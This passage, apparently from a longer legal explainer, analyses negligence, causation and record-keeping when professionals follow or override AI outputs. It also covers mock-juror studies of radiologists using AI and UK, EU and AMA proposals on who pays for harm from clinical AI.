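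Causation depends on which breach the man's lawyer alleges. The stronger allegation is that the trainer should have asked about the man's health and referred him to a dietitian, because a competent dietitian would probably have set the limit at 64 g. The more obvious allegation, that the trainer didn't read the draft, is weaker because he could reply that 128 g would have looked normal to him, so reading it would have changed nothing.

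Using a chatbot to write the plan doesn't protect the trainer from liability. Whittaker, who sat on the expert group behind the Statement, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the group concluded a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

The man's own conduct could reduce his damages. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI route across tidal sands despite knowing of the danger. A court might hold the man partly responsible if he ignored his doctor's advice to limit protein, or if he hid his kidney disease when the trainer asked. If nobody had warned him, he had no reason to think 128 g of protein was dangerous.

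### A dietitian checks the draft and misses the error

Suppose a dietitian spends 25 minutes on the same draft, corrects the potassium and the energy, but overlooks the protein. She owes the man a duty of care, but missing an error does not automatically breach it, because the standard is reasonable care and careful people sometimes miss things.

It matters which error she missed. Protein is one of the first targets a competent dietitian checks for a man with an eGFR of 38, so she would have trouble finding colleagues to defend the omission. Spending 25 minutes on the review shows that she took it seriously, but it doesn't excuse missing a basic item. If she had instead trusted a reputable food database that listed the wrong potassium content for one brand of soup, responsible colleagues might well say they would have done the same.

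If her employer had scheduled 40 drafts a day, the pressure probably wouldn't lower the standard she had to meet. But the schedule could give the man a separate claim against the clinic for running an unsafe system, in addition to the clinic's liability for her mistake.

Causation may be the hardest thing for him to prove, because his kidneys might have got worse anyway. Suppose the experts agree that 20 in 100 men like him would have had such a decline on the right diet, and 30 in 100 on the high-protein one. The high-protein diet then caused only 10 of those 30 declines, so the chance that the error caused his injury is one in three, which is not enough. If 50 in 100 would have declined on the high-protein diet, the error would account for 30 of the 50, or 60%, and he would probably succeed. Courts are cautious about deciding cases on statistics alone, but the example shows that a client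 can fail to win damages even when a clear breach raised his risk by half.

English law has exceptions to the "but for" test, and the taskforce saw no reason in principle why they couldn't apply to AI. In *Fairchild*, the claimants had worked with asbestos for several employers, and scientists could not identify which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. A separate doctrine can apply when several breaches of duty each made a material contribution to the harm, but none was necessary for it on its own.

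Neither exception fits this man well. *Fairchild* concerned a single kind of hazard that several employers had wrongly created, and courts have been reluctant to extend it. The other possible cause of his decline is his own disease, which did not result from anyone's breach of duty. Even if he proved that the diet made his kidneys worse, the court would have to estimate how far his eGFR would have fallen without it and compensate him only for the additional decline.

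### A dietitian overrides a correct warning

In the third version, the software sets protein at 64 g and warns that more could harm a man with poor kidney function. The dietitian changes the target to 128 g because she wants him to keep his muscle.

Her duty is the same, and whether she breached it depends on her reasons. She might suspect that his muscle mass had made his eGFR misleadingly low. If she asked his doctor for a different kidney test and kept him at 64 g until the result came back, nobody could criticise her. If that test suggested healthy kidneys, a higher target could be reasonable even if the test later proved wrong.

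But suppose she raised the target because the software had given several false warnings that month. Those false warnings are a reason to check this one against the kidney guideline, but she can't learn anything from them about this man's kidneys.

Dismissing a correct warning can also leave a dietitian in a worse position than missing the error, because she can hardly argue afterwards that the danger was difficult to see. In *Ayinde*, the judges accepted that the law centre's solicitor had not meant to mislead anyone, but they still found his response inadequate because the council's solicitor had written to him explaining that the cases did not exist.

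Part of causation is also easier to prove in the third version, because the software's original target of 64 g shows what the man would have received if the dietitian had left the draft alone. In the second, he has to show what would have happened if she had noticed the error. In both versions, he must prove that the extra protein damaged his kidneys.

### Why following or rejecting an output is not a defence

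All three of these advisers could be liable, both the two who followed a wrong output and the one who rejected a right one. A court would ask whether each decision was reasonable given what the adviser knew or should have found out at the time, so neither "I followed the software" nor "I used my own judgement" would be a sufficient defence on its own.

| Decision | Good reasons | Poor reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
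| Follows a wrong output | Probably no breach | Breach, with liability if it causes harm |
| Rejects a correct output | Probably no breach | Breach, with liability if it causes harm |
| Follows a correct output | No breach | Possible breach, but usually no loss |
| Rejects a wrong output | No breach | Possible breach, but usually no loss |

The last column shows how much liability depends on luck. Two dietitians who both sign drafts unread are equally careless, but only the one whose software made a harmful mistake has to pay damages. A regulator can still discipline the other, since it doesn't have to wait for an injury.

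The table also gives a professional no legal reason to prefer one kind of mistake over the other. She will be liable if she follows an output whose error a competent colleague would have noticed, or rejects a warning that a competent colleague would have heeded. This holds even if she follows every output to avoid blame for overriding, or rejects every output to show her independence.

### What the records must show

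Because the adviser's reasons matter so much, she needs evidence of what they were at the time. Clyde & Co recommend that clinicians who use a chatbot document why they chose it, what prompt they gave it, how they applied its output to the particular patient and why they agreed with that output. Vos has given lawyers and judges similar advice, which Hughes-Williams and Brain summarise as checking the output and keeping a clear audit trail to prove they did.

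A note such as "AI output reviewed and accepted" does little to show how carefully she checked the output, because she could have written it after ten seconds or 25 minutes. "Protein 64 g, matches my own estimate for eGFR 38" shows that she compared the protein target with her own estimate for the client's kidney function. If she overrides the software, the note should state the fact it lacked or misread and how she confirmed that fact.

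Different records bear on different steps of the claim:

| Question in dispute | Useful evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Did the software have the relevant facts? | The prompt, and the chart as it stood that day |
| Was it reasonable to use this tool? | The clinic's tests, staff training and the vendor's stated limits |
| Did she review the output properly? | Her own estimate, her corrections and a log of the time she spent |
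| What would have happened otherwise? | The original output, including any warnings, and the software version |
| Did the plan cause the injury? | Blood tests before and after, and notes on what the client really ate |

The clinic holds most of the evidence about training and testing. Clyde & Co advise defendants to preserve it, along with audit trails and evidence of the extent of human oversight. The employee who made the decision may have no access to these records, particularly if she has since left, which makes her own notes on the client more important.

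Good records can also help the client, because a log that shows a ten-second review is strong evidence of carelessness. A clinic would be unwise to stop keeping logs for that reason, since a judge may draw unfavourable conclusions when a professional can't produce records she should have.

Forey's case shows the danger of deleting research records. She said her citations came from a list of cases she had compiled herself. A senior barrister in her chambers advised her to delete the list and use a recognised legal search engine in future. This was sensible research advice, but she followed it while her conduct was under scrutiny. She then had no list to show the High Court and couldn't explain where the fake cases had come from. The judges asked her regulator to look into how the list came to be deleted and whether anyone could recover it.

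## Who is held liable when AI-assisted advice causes harm

Good records help a court decide who was at fault, but someone else often pays the damages. A dietitian's clinic or insurer usually covers damages for her mistakes, and the clinic's contract with the software company may determine which business bears the cost.

Courts have had little chance to test these arrangements. Richard Anderson runs The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US, and has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). He argues in Medical Economics' *An unstable situation* (2026) that courts are used to lawsuits against physicians and hospitals but have hardly any precedent for claims about an AI system's decisions.

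### Who can end up paying

Suppose the dietitian who overlooked the 128 g of protein works for an English clinic, and a court awards her client £100,000. The client would normally have claimed against the clinic, which is liable for its employees' negligence and is more likely to have the money. The clinic's insurer pays up to the policy limit and may then raise the premium. A self-employed trainer's client has no employer to claim against, and the trainer's insurer may refuse to pay if he prescribed a kidney diet but his policy covers only exercise instruction.

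The software company may be liable too, if its carelessness contributed to the harm. When several parties are liable for the same injury, English law generally lets the client collect the full sum from any one of them, who can then claim a contribution from the others. If the court holds the clinic 40% responsible and the software company 60%, the client can take all £100,000 from the clinic, which then has to recover £60,000 from the company. If the company is bankrupt, the clinic bears the whole loss. US states differ, and in some the client would bear part of the loss.

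### Vendors' terms

Software contracts commonly change that result through clauses such as these:

- A disclaimer states that the software only supports decisions and that the professional makes them.
- A liability cap limits what the vendor owes its customer, for example to one year's fees.
- An indemnity clause obliges one party to reimburse the other for claims that third parties bring.

If the clinic's contract caps the vendor's liability at £10,000, the clinic recovers £10,000 instead of £60,000 and bears the other £90,000. If the clinic has also agreed to indemnify the vendor for patients' claims, it may recover nothing, and may have to repay the vendor whatever the patient wins by suing the vendor directly. A large hospital can negotiate such terms, but a clinic with two dietitians probably has to accept them or buy something else.

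In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from using a contract term to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. But two businesses, such as an adviser and its AI supplier, can still agree which of them will ultimately pay compensation to a client who did not sign their contract.

A vendor's terms can affect a patient's claim even if the patient never saw them. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Terms that tell clinicians to use independent judgement, like those for ChatGPT for Healthcare, are sensible advice but could also give the vendor a similar defence.

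The Alabama result may not be typical. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts in many parts of the United States are holding AI companies responsible for the behavior of systems they designed, trained or deployed.

### Mock jurors and a warning the radiologist rejected

With so few real cases to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. According to AZmed's summary, *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The patient with the brain bleed suffered irreversible brain damage, and the patient with lung cancer died. AZmed sells AI for radiology, so it has an interest in how people read the results.

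2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes a study that randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of a case in which a radiologist missed a problem. In one version, the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, the AI either flagged the problem or also missed it, and participants either were or weren't told how often the AI was wrong. Each participant answered one yes/no question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

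When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. For lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) put the figure for a brain bleed missed without any AI at just over 56%. Compared with using no AI, support for the plaintiff was therefore about 17 percentage points higher when the AI disagreed with the radiologist and about 6 points lower when it agreed. With roughly 130 people in each group, the 6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

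It can be fair to expect more of a radiologist whose software has flagged a bleed, because she has more reason to look again than one who has had no warning. Jurors who judged her more harshly were therefore not necessarily biased in favour of machines. They also took the warning's reliability into account, which makes the result less worrying. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were wrong, the share siding with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

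They may even have given that information too much weight. If half of the flags are right, a flagged patient has a 50% chance of having a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to check again.

In a trial, each side would quote the error rate that helped its case. Sheppard, a co-author of the team's later work, told the managed care journal AJMC (2026) that simple facts such as false positive rates can have a big influence on juries. The kidney screening tool described earlier wrongly flagged only 10% of healthy gym members, but 84.5% of its flags were wrong because few members had the disease. Both figures are correct, but the patient's lawyer would quote the 10% and the radiologist's lawyer would quote the 84.5%.

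### Reading the scan before and after the AI

The same team then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged on the scan of a 50-year-old with acute neurological symptoms. In one version, she read the scan once, with the AI result available. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI result and again afterwards.

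Nearly 75% of participants found that she had failed in her duty of care after the single reading, and 53% after the double reading. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The double-reading figure was nearly the same as in scenarios without AI (AJMC, 2026).

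The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the patient did no better in the second. Participants gave her credit for a careful process, much as courts do when they decide whether a professional took reasonable care. The experiment can't show whether reading twice finds more bleeds, and a hospital that adopted the practice only to impress juries would be using radiologists' time for the wrong purpose. But the result gives professionals a legal reason, as well as the clinical ones, to form their own view first.

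### Accepting or rejecting advice about treatment

In both of those experiments the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested a treatment decision in which neither choice was obviously correct. It repeated a study of 2,000 US adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), and added German participants. US juries decide whether a physician was negligent, whereas German judges rely heavily on independent medical experts they appoint, so the German physicians in the study stood in for those experts.

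Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and her physician had accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings by the dose she received.

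| Dose she received | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, but its other statistics show what the figure should be.)

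Among US adults, the AI's support raised the physician's average reasonableness rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose she chose. Participants therefore judged a physician who gave standard treatment against the AI's advice slightly less reasonable than one who gave the same treatment with its support. All the averages were above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average leaned towards judging the physician reasonable, even when she had rejected standard advice.

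Tacconelli and colleagues found that accepting and rejecting the AI's advice received statistically equivalent scores when it recommended the nonstandard dose. They conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage physicians from following personalised AI advice. The evidence for this is good in the US sample but weaker among German physicians, for whom the 90% confidence interval includes a score up to 0.67 points higher for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. That is nearly as large as the 0.72-point difference the same physicians showed when the advice was standard.

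This conclusion also conflicts with Anderson's warning, reported by KevinMD, that physicians can put themselves at legal risk by following AI advice that departs from the standard of care. Anderson may still be right about court cases, because the participants never heard a witness explain the reasons for the standard dose.

### What mock jurors cannot show

The percentages in these studies describe individuals who read a short text alone. Real jurors hear witnesses for both sides, receive instructions from a judge and then argue with each other, any of which could change their minds.

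The percentage of individuals who side with the plaintiff also isn't the plaintiff's chance of winning. Suppose a court drew 12 jurors at random from the population in the *Nature Health* study, each as likely to side with the plaintiff as the study found. At least seven would side with the plaintiff about 95% of the time after a single reading, but only about 47% of the time after a double reading. The 22-point difference among individuals would become a 48-point difference in how often most of the jury sided with the plaintiff. Deliberation might widen that difference or remove it.

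The experiments also leave out patients who never sue, weak cases that lawyers turn down, and claims that settle. Participants in the *NEJM AI* study judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and Tacconelli and colleagues told their participants that causation was not in dispute. As the dietitian's case showed, causation can be the hardest thing for a client to prove.

Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded people who failed attention checks or did not finish, leaving 1,202 of the 2,291 US adults. English judges decide negligence claims like these without a jury, so the studies offer little evidence of how a dietitian would fare in England. They are better evidence of how the public views an override than of how often a professional will lose in court.

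### The incentive to defer, or to order another test

A professional who believes that juries punish disagreement with AI has a reason to stop disagreeing. A doctor can also protect herself by practicing defensive medicine, ordering tests or treatment mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Bernstein raises this concern in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), warning that extra scans and examinations raise costs and make patients anxious.

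Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and two of them do show a problem. If she orders a further test for everyone, 98 people will be tested unnecessarily. Few of them will have an injury to sue over, but either of the other two might have a strong claim if she missed their problem. She therefore has a legal incentive to test all 100, whatever the condition. Doing 50 tests to find each case may be well worth it for a brain bleed, but for a growth that would never have caused trouble, the tests could lead to needless biopsies.

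Software also leaves a record of each disagreement between it and the radiologist. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of the strains on the profession, notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images. Years later, a patient's lawyer could show a jury the spot that the software marked and the radiologist dismissed.

A professional who defers to an AI's output defeats the purpose of reviewing it. Deferring also protects her from liability less than she might expect. In the brain bleed case, half of the participants sided with the plaintiff even when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

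These experiments didn't measure how professionals respond to legal risk, so they don't show how many defer or order extra tests because of it. Fear of liability is common, though. AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that physicians ranked clear liability frameworks highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI.

Some legislators have tried to protect professionals' independent judgement. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) describes a new California law that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. That should help a clinician whose manager wants her to override the AI less often, but a jury can still find her judgement negligent.

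### Clinicians as a "liability sink"

Medical Protection, part of the Medical Protection Society (MPS), is a not-for-profit organisation that supports doctors and dentists facing claims. It called for law reform in a paper that *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) discussed in June. Medical Protection argues that clinicians can face a claim whether they reject an AI output or follow it. If they reject a suitable output and the patient does badly, the patient may accuse them of negligence. Clinicians who follow an unsuitable output risk becoming the "liability sink", the obvious target for damages, despite having little control over the software and perhaps little understanding of it.

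The first half of this argument is weaker than it seems. A clinician choosing between two treatments without AI also risks a claim whichever she picks, and the law protects her if her choice was reasonable. The second half is stronger. Patients know who treated them, while the developer may be in another country and may have a contract that sends the claim back to the clinic. Bettelheim also cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Because people think the human operator controls the technology, the researchers wrote, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

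Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for bad outcomes from AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Phillips, a patent attorney, accepts that doctors need protection when they lack the time or knowledge to assess a tool. But she points out that somebody in the hospital's procurement team should have assessed it, and that courts can use negligence law to divide blame between a hospital that deployed AI irresponsibly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its effectiveness. She thinks the law mainly lacks predictability, because no body of case law yet applies negligence to medical AI. Few governments have legislated on this either. In a World Health Organization survey cited in a Becker's Hospital Review commentary, only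 four European countries reported having liability standards for AI errors.

### The AMA's division of responsibility

The AMA's governance framework of 13 October 2026 covers AI that performs clinical functions. Accountability depends on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. A clinic that chose diet software and set a schedule of 40 drafts a day would therefore carry more responsibility than a dietitian who had no say in either decision.

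On 29 October the AMA set out a liability framework for clinical AI that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argued that physicians should not be expected to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

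The AMA's House of Delegates went further on 9 November and called for legislation. The policy, as reported by Bettelheim and by NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, would have these effects:

- Physicians would not be liable when an AI product harms a patient although they used it as intended.
- Physicians would not be liable for choosing not to use an AI tool or for declining its recommendation.
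- The vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable for harm from a defective clinical AI product.
- Hospitals, insurers and others that require the use of a particular AI product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The AMA's best example is a plausible AI recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis that the physician cannot verify. Negligence law already protects her if no reasonable physician would have noticed the problem, as the AMA's opponents could point out, but she may spend years defending the claim before a court agrees.

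The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, has proposed a more radical way to move liability to the AI company. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the institute's model bill, under which a state would license an AI company as a health care provider. A patient who relied on the service would have a provider–patient relationship with the company and could therefore sue it.

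The licensing test is lenient, however. A new company would get a provisional licence for two years, and if the state took more than 90 days to decide, the company would get the licence automatically on the basis of its own sworn statement. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

### The case against shielding professionals

The AMA's proposals would protect a physician whether she follows or rejects an AI output. Depending on how legislators drafted them, they could cover almost any decision she made about AI. A similar law for dietitians would clearly benefit the one who raised protein to 128 g despite a correct warning, even if her only reason was annoyance with the software.

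The scope of the liability shield depends largely on what "as intended" means. If the vendor's instructions call for professionals to review every output independently, a physician who signed after ten seconds did not use the product as intended, and the shield would mainly protect people whom negligence law already protects. If the phrase means only that she used the software for the right kind of patient, the shield would protect her even if she signed a draft without reading it.

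Broadly shielding professionals from liability would remove one of the few incentives to check AI output carefully. The professional is often the only person who can notice that the software lacks a fact, because she can question the client. A developer can't discover, for example, that a dietitian's client has kidney disease. Making the developer pay whenever the software fails to ask would encourage better software, but it wouldn't reward the dietitian for questioning her client.

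Patients usually don't choose the software, and Phillips notes that its provider may be insolvent or hard to pursue abroad. If the law bars claims against the physician, a patient could be left with a valid claim and nobody to pay it. The compulsory insurance that the AMA calls for would partly address this objection, but only if it is in force before physicians are protected from liability.

A narrower rule would address most of the AMA's concerns. It could protect an employee from liability when her employer required the tool and she could not reasonably have found the error, and hold the employer or vendor liable instead. She would still be liable for ignoring a warning without a reason or approving a plan she had not read.

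### Software as a product

A client who sues a software vendor for negligence must prove that the vendor was careless, which is difficult if the client can't see how the software was built or tested. Product liability claims don't require this proof. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product is liable for the injury the product causes, even if the producer took reasonable care.

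Medical Protection argues that the Act leaves a gap because courts have held that software is not a "product". Phillips describes the position as not entirely settled, and the Law Commission plans to review the law. In its consultation draft, the UKJT took the view that the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but generally not standalone AI. Diet software built into kitchen scales could therefore fall under the Act, while the same software sold as a website generally would not.

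The EU has removed this distinction. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly covers software and AI systems. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) adds that drug and device companies that embed AI in devices, apps or patient support programmes count as manufacturers. The EU adopted the directive in October 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws. The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, while products already on the market stay under the old rules.

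| Question | UK | EU, under the new directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is standalone software a product? | Probably not | Yes |
| Must the client prove carelessness? | Yes, for standalone software | No, but he must prove a defect, damage and a causal link |
| What if the software is too complex to explain? | He must still prove his case, with expert help | A court can presume a defect or causal link if one is likely and proof is excessively difficult |
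| What if the vendor is abroad? | He may have to pursue it there | He can often claim against an importer or representative in the EU |

The directive does not make every bad output a defect. If the dietitian's software had the man's eGFR of 38 and still set protein at 128 g, he would have a good argument that the software was not as safe as people are entitled to expect. If the trainer never entered the kidney disease, the developer could reply that the software worked properly on the facts it was given. The man might answer that diet software should ask about kidney disease before it sets a protein target. Courts have yet to decide such a case.

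The directive covers products rather than professional services, so it leaves claims against the dietitian to national law. But it prevents the manufacturer from using a contract to escape liability to an injured person, or from paying him less because somebody else contributed to the harm. If defective software injured the man, the vendor could not reduce his compensation on the grounds that a dietitian had missed the error, although it could ask her clinic for a contribution afterwards.
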